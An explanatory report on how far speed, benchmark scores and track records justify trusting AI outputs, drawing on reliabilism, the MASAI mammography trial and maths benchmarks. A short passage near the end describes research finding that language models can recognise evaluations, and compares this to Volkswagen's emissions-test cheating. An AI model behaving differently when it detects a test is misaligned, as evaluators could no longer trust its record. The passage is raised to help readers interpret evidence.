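Another large study can look as if it found the same thing, but it answers a different question. Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014), in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, analysed 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 who took part in the German trial of an international survey of adult skills. Some tasks tested reading. Others were problems to solve on a computer, such as finding information on the web that met several criteria. The researchers wanted to know whether time predicts a correct answer once one has allowed for the person's skill and the difficulty of the task. In simplified form, their model was

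$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \text{skill} + \text{easiness} + \beta_1 \cdot \text{time}$$

where "time" is the logarithm of the time spent. A positive $\beta_1$ means that longer times go with correct answers. They found $\beta_1 = 0.56$ for problem solving and $-0.61$ for reading. Within problem solving, the effect of time was larger on harder tasks.

Goldhammer and colleagues explain that practised readers do much of the work automatically, so a fast answer is a sign of fluency, whereas a new problem needs deliberate steps that take time. But the positive effect of time in problem solving was weaker among able solvers than among poor ones. The study therefore shows that on hard problems longer times go with correct answers, most of all for people who find such problems difficult. It doesn't show that able people take longer over hard problems, though Goldhammer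 and colleagues cite other studies, of reasoning tests, in which more able people were slower. One reason may be that people who care about the result take more time.

They also distinguish between one person speeding up and one person being faster than another, which matters for machines. When a person speeds up on a given task, she usually makes more mistakes, which is the familiar trade-off between speed and accuracy. But fast people don't necessarily make more mistakes than slow people. A skilled reader can be both faster and more accurate than a beginner, even though she too would do worse if she rushed. So we can infer little about whether somebody is right from how long she took, unless we also know how hard the task was and how fast she normally works.

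### Formal definitions of machine intelligence

Computer scientists have proposed definitions of intelligence that apply to any system, and these treat time very differently. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine an agent that interacts with an environment. On each turn the agent receives an observation and a reward and then chooses an action. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does in every computable environment:

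$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple environments count for most of the score.

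The formula does not include time. The environment waits for the agent to act, so Dennett's fast and slow twins would get the same score. Legg and Hutter could defend this as a definition of what an agent can do in principle, but it makes the score a bad guide to what an agent can do in a limited time. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

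The computer scientist Leonid Levin had proposed a way to charge for time in the 1970s. His measure of the complexity of an output $x$, known as $Kt$, is

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p)\,\}$$

where $p$ ranges over the programs that produce $x$, $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits, and $t(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. Suppose a program has to produce a 40-bit password and can test its guesses on the lock. It could contain the password, which costs 40 bits of length but hardly any time. Or it could be a very short program that tries all $2^{40}$ possibilities, which costs about 40 bits for time. By Levin's measure the two are about equally expensive. Block's lookup table is an extreme case of storing the answer.

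$Kt$ uses the logarithm of running time, so taking a million times as many steps adds only about 20 bits. It counts steps rather than seconds, so slower hardware makes no difference. It measures how hard an output is to produce, so it isn't a score for an agent.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, used ideas from both approaches to design a practical test. Its environments must respond within a reasonable time, which rules out those that are simple to describe but take too long to compute. The test runs in real time and adjusts its difficulty to how well the agent is doing. They call it an *anytime* test because an examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate of the agent's intelligence. The estimate improves the longer the test runs. Of these definitions, this is the one in which real time matters, because an agent that thinks too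 long gets less done before the test ends.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objects to measuring a system's skill without asking how the system acquired it. A system can reach almost any level of skill at one task if its makers supply enough training data or build in enough knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how different the new situations are from the old ones. On this view, a quick learner is one that needs few examples, so a child who grasps a game after three rounds is more intelligent in that respect than a program that needs three million, even if the program finishes its rounds sooner.

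### How two AI benchmarks count

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, applies a similar idea. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a system has to learn by playing what the goal is and how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions the system takes with the number taken by people new to the game. It doesn't count reasoning between actions, so a system could compute for an hour before every move without lowering its score. The foundation reports the cost in dollars alongside the score, so readers can see whether a system needed few actions only because it did a huge amount of computing between them.

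The "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is easy to misread as a measure of how long a machine can work. The hours in it are human hours. METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks, many of them in software, takes a skilled person, and then has a model attempt them. If a task takes a person time $t$, METR's model of the chance of success is equivalent to

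$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to fit the results. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task in five minutes, or it may take all day. The horizon uses human time as a measure of difficulty, and doesn't record the machine's own speed.

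Dennett's twins suggest a way to compare all these measures, which is to ask whether the same system would do worse on slower hardware.

| Measure | What it counts | Does slower hardware lower the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction-time test | Seconds | Yes |
| Legg and Hutter's score | Reward, with no limit on time | No |
| Levin's $Kt$ | Program length and the logarithm of steps | No |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test | Reward in real time | Yes |
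| Chollet's definition | Experience needed to acquire a skill | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Actions, compared with people's | No, unless a run hits a time limit |
| METR's time horizon | Human working time on the tasks | No, unless a run hits a time limit |

A claim that one system is "faster" than another may therefore be true on one of these measures and false on the next.

### Test-time compute

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each word-piece, so the simplest way to make it compute more is to let it write more before it answers. This written reasoning is called its *chain of thought*, and the computation a trained model uses on one question is called *test-time compute*. Another way to increase test-time compute is to run the model several times on the same question and choose among the answers, for example by taking the most common one. The two methods can use the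 same amount of computation but take very different amounts of time, because separate attempts can run in parallel, while each step in a chain of thought can start only after the previous one finishes.

More reasoning often helps. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning and then controlled how long it thought. When the model was about to stop, they could add the word "Wait" to its text to make it continue, and it sometimes found and corrected a mistake. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%. That is only two more correct answers out of 30, but many other results also suggest that more reasoning helps.

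Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate, as Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues showed with a set of tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). In one task, the model has to count the fruits when somebody has an apple and an orange, but it is also given an irrelevant probability about their varieties. Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted by such details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models were better at ignoring the distractions but tended to treat a question as a familiar problem when it only resembled one. The researchers chose these tasks to bring out the effect, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use, and the models date from 2025.

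To find out whether longer reasoning helps a model, researchers have to vary the length of its reasoning on the *same* questions. Comparing long and short answers to different questions can mislead them, for the reason Goldhammer and colleagues gave about people. If a model writes more on harder questions and also gets more of them wrong, its long answers will be less accurate than its short ones, even if every extra paragraph improved its chances.

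### Open mathematical problems on a fixed budget

The experiments above used questions with known answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead tested models on 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026, taken from a collection of problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It got one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

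Only one of the five models tested, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved any of the 68. It solved two, one in 15 hours for $218 and the other in 16 hours for $247. At about $15 an hour, the $300 budget lasts around 20 hours, so in practice it ran out long before the 72-hour limit.

The $300 budget was also inexact. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time of the test, so the software calculated costs using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 went on to $545 or more. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a third solution that had cost $405. The correction is fair, though they acknowledge that a model with accurate information about its remaining budget might have paced itself differently.

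They then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to its set-up. Across all attempts, including the original run, it solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
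| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all these attempts at over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the original run. (The $20,000 is about what 68 attempts at $300 would cost. Since the failed attempts actually spent $545 or more, the real bill for that run was probably over $35,000.) It would be natural to conclude that Astra solves more when it thinks for longer, but the extra money bought both longer attempts and more of them. Repetition alone can make a big difference. If a model has a one in three chance of solving a problem each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in three attempts is

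$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.70$$

Problem 548 looks like a case of this kind. In the original run Astra spent at least $545 on it and failed, while a different attempt succeeded for $363. More time can't explain that success, so it must have come from luck or a change in the set-up. Problem 571 is harder to interpret. The successful attempt cost $617, more than any failed attempt in the original run, so the extra time may have been necessary. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the problems it never solved. To separate the effects, somebody would have to vary the budget while keeping the number of attempts fixed, and then do the reverse. Adamczewski and Bloom say they would welcome such a study.

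The duration of a successful attempt is also a poor guide to its result. Astra took 27 hours to disprove problem 1 in one attempt and 84 in another, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the two disproofs are essentially the same. The slowest of the six successful attempts at problem 74 took almost four times as long as the fastest, and all six passed the same check. Some of the time goes into translating the mathematics into Lean rather than into mathematical ideas, and that translation can take a huge amount of work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long, but a Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

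The count of five is already out of date as a measure of what is possible. According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. So failing to solve a problem within $300 was weak evidence that AI couldn't solve it.

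ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. This figure isn't comparable to Astra's 15 hours because it measures computation, and the wait could be shorter or longer depending on how many processors share the work. It is also an average over results, so it presumably leaves out the computation spent on the many problems that yielded nothing. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* adds that OpenAI did not publish times for individual problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says people should treat claims that a single agent solved problems in one go as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

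## Justifying a conclusion by the system's track record

We can learn more about whether an answer is right from how often the system's earlier answers were right than from how long it took to answer, which reveals little. Many users of opaque systems have no evidence except this track record. Reliabilism is the theory of justification that best suits such evidence, although a good record and a reliable process aren't quite the same thing.

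### Goldman's theory and Durán's indicators

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the theory known as *process reliabilism* in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). People generally regard beliefs as justified if they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, and as unjustified if they come from guesswork or wishful thinking. Goldman's explanation was that the first three usually produce true beliefs and the other two don't.

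He also addressed defeaters, holding that a belief is not justified if the person could have used another reliable way of thinking that would have made her give it up. This covers the radiologist who hears that her scanner is faulty, since she could reason from that news.

Durán and Formanek quote Goldman's example of two coffee machines that each make a good espresso today, one because it is reliable and the other by luck. The reliable machine is more likely to make a good one tomorrow, even though the two have the same record so far. A track record is therefore evidence of reliability, but it can mislead. For this reason, Durán prefers to define reliability as a propensity, meaning how the system *would* perform over an appropriate range of cases.

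Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations with one important change. Goldman doesn't ask anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek let the user rely on a reliable simulation without further argument, but a researcher who cites a test as evidence of its reliability must have reasons to trust the test. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. In 2018 they listed four sources of evidence:

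- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves the model's equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. For example, two very different simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one had 5–10% more people catching the disease.
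- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* A technique that worked in earlier programs brings some credit to a new one.
- *Expert knowledge.* Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a plausible range. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Some of this applies poorly to trained networks. There are no equations for tumour recognition to check a network against, and networks trained on the same scans may agree because they share the same mistakes. Durán's later version, which covers machine learning, has three broader types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, such as accuracy, error rates and tolerance to new kinds of data. The second is scientific practice, including whether the system uses sound concepts and expert knowledge. The third is social, and covers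 debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities. The "criminal face" network performed well technically, but Durán rejects it because it was not based on a defensible concept of criminality.

The indicators can also count against a system. Durán's example is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software properly, its error messages were cryptic, and nothing else in the machine stopped an overdose when the software failed.

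Durán doesn't say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, and he thinks the weights depend on context. His theory therefore works better as a list of things to ask about than as a test that a system passes or fails. Accuracy is the easiest indicator to quantify.

### What an error-free record shows

Suppose a system has handled 1,000 cases without an error. If its true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{1000}$. We can find the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

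$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If the error rate were above about 0.3%, a run of 1,000 cases without an error would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the upper limit at 95% confidence. The probability that the true rate is below 0.3% also depends on how plausible a high error rate was beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%. For $n$ error-free cases the limit is roughly $3/n$, so it takes about three million of them to lower the limit to one in a million.

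A perfect record on 1,000 cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the upper limit on the error rate is still 0.3%. At that rate, a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year would make 300 errors a year. If only ten of the 1,000 cases involved a rare type of tumour, the upper limit for that type is 26%. If the cases came in batches of ten, and the system would have got either every case in a batch right or every case wrong, the record is equivalent to about 100 independent cases and the overall limit rises to 3%.

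### Why most flags can be false alarms

A conclusion can also be weak even when the system's error rate is low. Suppose 10,000 people have a routine scan and 70 of them have cancer. The software flags 90% of the people with cancer (its *sensitivity*) and clears 95% of the people without it (its *specificity*).

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 63 | 497 | 560 |
| Cleared | 7 | 9,433 | 9,440 |
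| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

The software is right about 95% of these people, but only 63 of the 560 people it flags have cancer, which is about 11%. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because so many more people are healthy. In general,

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

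where *prevalence* is the share of people who have the disease. In a clinic where 30% of patients have cancer, the same software's flags would be right about 89% of the time.

A radiologist who believed that every flagged person in the screening programme had cancer would be wrong eight or nine times out of ten. By the reliabilist's standard, her belief would not be justified, even though it came from accurate software. Her belief that a *cleared* person is healthy would be wrong only about once in 1,350 cases. So we have to ask how often a particular kind of output leads to a true belief about people in a particular group, not only whether the software is reliable. The flag is still useful, because it raises the chance of cancer from 0.7% to 11%, which is a good reason for another test.

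The radiologist would be better off if the software gave a probability with each scan, provided that she could take the number at face value. A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, researchers can sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

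$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share correct}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives 400 with 70% confidence and gets 70% right, its calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.03$.

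A system can be perfectly calibrated without having any skill. Software that gave everybody in the screening example a 0.7% chance of cancer would be calibrated but useless. Calibration also depends on the population, so probabilities learned in the clinic would be much too high in the screening programme. The network in this report's first example scored a scan at 0.93, but its chance of being right may have been far from 93%.

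### The MASAI trial

The best evidence of this kind for an opaque medical system comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

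The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection rates come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

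| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to count the AI method as no worse if its rate of interval cancers was at most 1.2 times the standard rate. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed narrowly, because the top of the interval was just under 1.2. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI *reduces* interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts (82 against 93), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The university also reports that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

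The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, or $6.4/(6.4+1.55)$ for the AI group. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening or never caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is a reasonable inference, but none of these figures measures deaths from breast cancer.

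The earlier example also looks pessimistic next to the actual figures. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, where radiologists called 2.2% of women back for more tests. So about 28% of the women they called back had cancer, compared with 11% in the example. Most of the improvement comes from the lower false-positive rate, which was 1.5% instead of 5%.

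Researchers could run this trial without knowing what the network responds to. The philosopher Alex John London defended this kind of justification in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. Medical theories about mechanisms have also often been wrong. London concludes that doctors should demand good evidence that a system is accurate in a defined use, and should not give up accuracy to get an explanation.

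His argument fits MASAI well, because the researchers tested the software much as they would test a drug. But they tested a procedure in which radiologists read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't justify relying on the software alone. The analogy is much weaker for a language model that people consult about thousands of things, because nobody has run a trial for each one.

### Which past cases count

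Suppose the software flags the mammogram of a 42-year-old woman with dense breasts, taken on an old machine in a small clinic. Her result belongs to the class of all mammograms the software has read, but also to the classes of women in their forties, women with dense breasts and images from that machine. The software may have a different error rate in each, so it's unclear which rate decides whether the doctor is justified. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. (It matters much less where somebody can check the single answer directly, as with a proof.)

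A natural suggestion is to use the narrowest class that makes a difference to the error rate. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) argues that a statistical proposal by the philosopher James Beebe either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same thing as truth. The second could happen if we kept dividing the mammograms by every feature that affects the result, because we might end up with classes of one. The software's record in such a class would be 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong, so every true belief would come out as justified.

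Measuring reliability over all possible inputs doesn't work either. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman points out that an AI system can be unreliable over all possible inputs but reliable over a substantial local range. It would be strange to distrust a system that reads mammograms because it misclassifies holiday photographs. He argues that we have to measure reliability over a smaller range, and that dividing the process more finely won't solve such cases.

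Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, shows how a system's reliability can depend on where it is used. Durán reports that it did well in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. He thinks it may have been reliable only in the setting it was built for. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the system could disagree with local doctors without being wrong, and because, as Durán notes, IBM's claims about its success were inflated.

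In practice, researchers check the divisions they have some reason to think matter. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density, which helps the 42-year-old's doctor. But nobody can check every division, because each one leaves fewer cases and a wider margin of error. Choosing which divisions to check doesn't solve the philosophical problem, since it relies on a prior judgement about what matters, but doctors make the same kind of judgement whenever they apply a drug trial to a patient.

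### Changed conditions and rare disasters

A good record can also stop applying when the surroundings change. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of dragonflies, which find water by looking for polarised light. This works well until they meet a pool of oil, which polarises light even more strongly than water, so they land in it and get stuck. A dragonfly's long record of finding water would not help it avoid the oil.

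The Ariane 5 rocket's software failed in a similar way. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes how engineers reused a module from the Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the 16 bits the module allotted to it. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

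Durán uses the case to discuss Humphreys's objection that reliability can't depend only on how often a system is right. A single error can be so grave that we should stop calling the system reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán first replies that if an error doesn't recur when someone runs the algorithm again under similar conditions, it may have been a random glitch, and we can keep our opinion of the algorithm. This reply covers few cases, because a trained network with fixed weights will normally give the same output for the same scan every time, even when that output is wrong. Nor does it help with the rocket, since the same launch couldn't be repeated to see whether the error recurred.

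His treatment of systematic errors is more useful. He traces them to indicators of reliability that are inadequate, incorrect or missing:

- An indicator is *inadequate* if it holds only in some conditions. For example, a face recognition system may be reliable until people start wearing surgical masks.
- It is *incorrect* if it is the wrong sort of evidence, like the accuracy score of the "criminal face" network.
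- It is *missing* if nobody considered something that mattered. NarxCare, a program that looks for signs of drug misuse in prescription records, wrongly flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name.

In the mask case, Durán suggests calling the system reliable only under stated conditions, here for uncovered faces. This is sensible, but someone has to know which conditions matter, preferably before an error occurs. We could also answer Humphreys by separating belief from action. If a system errs once in 10,000 cases, we may be justified in believing any one output, but the harm from that one error makes it wrong to act on the output without a second check.

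Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that changed conditions are an especially serious problem for deep learning because networks are opaque. Developers usually test a network on examples held out of its training but drawn from the same source. Networks that do equally well on that test can behave very differently in use, and unusual cases may be much more common in the world than in the test. Researchers can examine an ordinary scientific model's assumptions to see where it might fail, but they can't do that with a network. Duede therefore concludes that a network's past accuracy alone doesn't justify believing that it is reliable.

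This is convincing about laboratory tests, but less so about a trial like MASAI, which measured results in the ordinary screening programme where hospitals would use the software. Even there, someone has to notice when conditions change, and Smart and colleagues recommend checking periodically that a model still fits the population it serves. Looking inside the system might also help. Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, welcomes the reliabilist approach to medical AI but says its defenders underestimate some methods of making models more transparent. If such a method showed that a network relied on a mark left by one brand of scanner, a hospital would know not to trust the network's record after buying another brand.

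### Updates and tests that a model recognises

The makers of software keep changing it, unlike the makers of aspirin. MASAI tested version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers the two were about equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. In MASAI, a second radiologist read the mammograms that scored 10, so an update would change which women get a second reading.

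The new version may well be better, though these percentages can't show whether it is, because software that gave everyone a 10 would reach 100%. Either way, the trial tested a version that a hospital may no longer be running. The hospital can run the new version on old cases with known outcomes, provided that the developers did not train it on them, and compare the results. This is much cheaper than another trial, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

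Users also learn from experience when to trust a system and where it tends to go wrong. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses what happens to this experience after an update. Hatherley had earlier introduced the term *update opacity* for cases in which experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. A doctor may keep overruling the software on scans it used to misread, even though it now reads them correctly and makes new mistakes elsewhere. The doctor's decisions can therefore get worse for a while even if the update improved the software.

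Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds, so that users hear about a change only if it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. They argue against reporting every change, since a doctor in an emergency has no time to read release notes. They also reject telling users nothing, and they reject a ban on updates because models get worse as the world changes. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning an unforeseen change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley consider this threshold too coarse for users, because many smaller changes are legally permissible and still alter what an output means in practice.

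A track record can also mislead if the system behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. The cars' excellent laboratory record was therefore worthless as evidence of how much they polluted on the road. A language model can behave this way without anyone programming it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

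The calculation with 1,000 clean cases is valid only if the tests are a fair sample of later use. A model's ability to recognise tests undermines that assumption, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in them. If the model can tell tests from ordinary use, the clean record puts a limit only on its error rate in tests, however many tests of the same kind are added. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise, or they can check a random sample of the model's ordinary work afterwards. The second method is safer, but it works only if someone can eventually find out whether the ordinary work was right. Test recognition is hardly a concern for the mammography software, which receives only images, of the same kind in the trial as in normal screening.

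### The clairvoyant, the instrument and the expert

The philosopher Laurence BonJour gave the best-known version of the objection from unexplained hunches in 1980. He imagined a reliable clairvoyant called Norman, who has no evidence about whether such powers exist or whether he has them. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thinks the belief is irrational from Norman's point of view, and so unjustified, however reliable his clairvoyance is.

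A person who believes everything an app tells her without ever asking how often it is right resembles Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, even if the app is excellent. A reliabilist can insist that her beliefs are justified anyway. Or he can use Goldman's condition on defeaters and say that she should have noticed she had no reason to trust the app, and would then have stopped believing it. The second reply concedes most of BonJour's point, because it implies that people need some evidence about their sources.

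Unlike Norman, a hospital that has read the MASAI results can cite the system's record. Evidence of reliability therefore seems the right thing for organisations that use AI to ask for, whichever theory is correct. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues for a similar requirement on practical grounds. Because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences, the people responsible must assess whether a system is trustworthy rather than simply assume that its results are correct.

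We trust many things that we can't explain, and Duede asks whether AI resembles any of them. A Geiger counter is reliable because a physical process connects radiation to the reading, and that process works whether or not the user understands it. Seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on their telescopes, and Galileo could improve his, without a good theory of refraction. A computer simulation is reliable because people know the mathematical principles behind its procedure. Duede argues that a trained network has neither advantage, because no physical process links a tumour to the network's output the way radiation causes a click, and nobody knows which principles the weights embody.

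If a thermometer reads correctly at 20 and 22 degrees, we can trust it at 21. A fixed network is as constant as a Geiger counter in the sense that it computes the same formula every day, but that doesn't let us fill in the gaps between tests in the same way. The network may be right about two similar scans and wrong about a third that looks to us as if it falls between them.

Our trust in experts is another possible model for trusting a network. Smart and colleagues describe a bird-watcher who recognises a species at once but can't say exactly how. Her inability to explain doesn't stop us from believing her. But Duede says we rely on experts partly because we think they have good reasons for what they say, and trusting them usually involves believing they mean well. Neither assumption clearly applies to a network. He concludes that belief in the reliability of deep learning needs a new kind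 of justification.

Someone who knows nothing about birds can't judge the bird-watcher's reasons anyway. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman suggested that a layperson in this position can consider how well rival experts argue, whether other experts agree, what credentials they have, whether they have interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right. He thought an expert's track record was especially promising evidence, because people can sometimes check a conclusion they couldn't have reached themselves. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would.

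A user can ask the same questions about an AI system, but the answers are less informative. Agreement between models is weak evidence if they learned from the same data, just as agreement among the followers of one guru is. Credentials are also harder to interpret. Because of how people learn medicine, a doctor who has passed difficult exams can almost certainly do the easy parts of the job, but a network that does well on difficult cases may still fail on an easy one. So although we can infer a lot about a person from a short record, we need a network's record on the particular task.

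### Reliability and moral justification

Smart and colleagues largely accept reliabilism as an account of when to *believe* a machine. They think demands for explainable AI may be misplaced if they are meant only to make belief reasonable, since a reliable process can do that without an explanation. But they deny that reliability is enough to justify a decision with serious consequences for someone. Such a decision must also be open to challenge, and a person must answer for it, and they say a black box with a good record meets neither requirement.

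Their main example is COMPAS, the US courts' program for predicting reoffending. Even if its scores were accurate on average, a prisoner can't tell the program about circumstances that make his case different. It groups him with people who resemble him statistically, and can't explain why he in particular would be arrested again. Smart and colleagues recommend a moral "wrapper" of human procedures around the system, which its operators should design and test so that people can contest its output and hold someone responsible. (Whether a court has the authority to use such a system at all is a further question.)

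They are right that accuracy doesn't settle this, but they blame opacity too much. Officials could apply a simple one-page points system so rigidly that nobody could argue with it, and a judge could listen to new evidence and disregard the score of a program that nobody understands. The patient whom NarxCare flagged wouldn't need to know how the program works to show that the prescriptions were for her pets. She would, however, need to know that the prescriptions had counted against her, and she couldn't learn that from the program's overall accuracy.

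## Checking a conclusion without knowing how it was reached

People can sometimes check a conclusion directly, as the patient whom NarxCare flagged could. The system's track record then hardly matters, because they have evidence about this particular answer.

### Finding the factors of 8051

Suppose somebody wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. The obvious method is to divide by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes, from 2 to 79, all leave a remainder, and the next one, 83, works. To check the answer she only has to multiply 83 by 97. (There is a shortcut, since 8051 is $90^2 - 7^2$, which equals $(90-7)(90+7)$. The mathematician Carl Pomerance has recalled failing this problem in a school contest because he spent too long looking for a trick.)

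Multiplying the factors checks the answer equally well whether they came from 23 divisions, the shortcut, a neural network or a guess. Finding factors also becomes harder relative to checking them as the numbers grow. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about $n^2$ steps, while the number of steps in the best known factoring methods for ordinary computers grows faster than any power of $n$.

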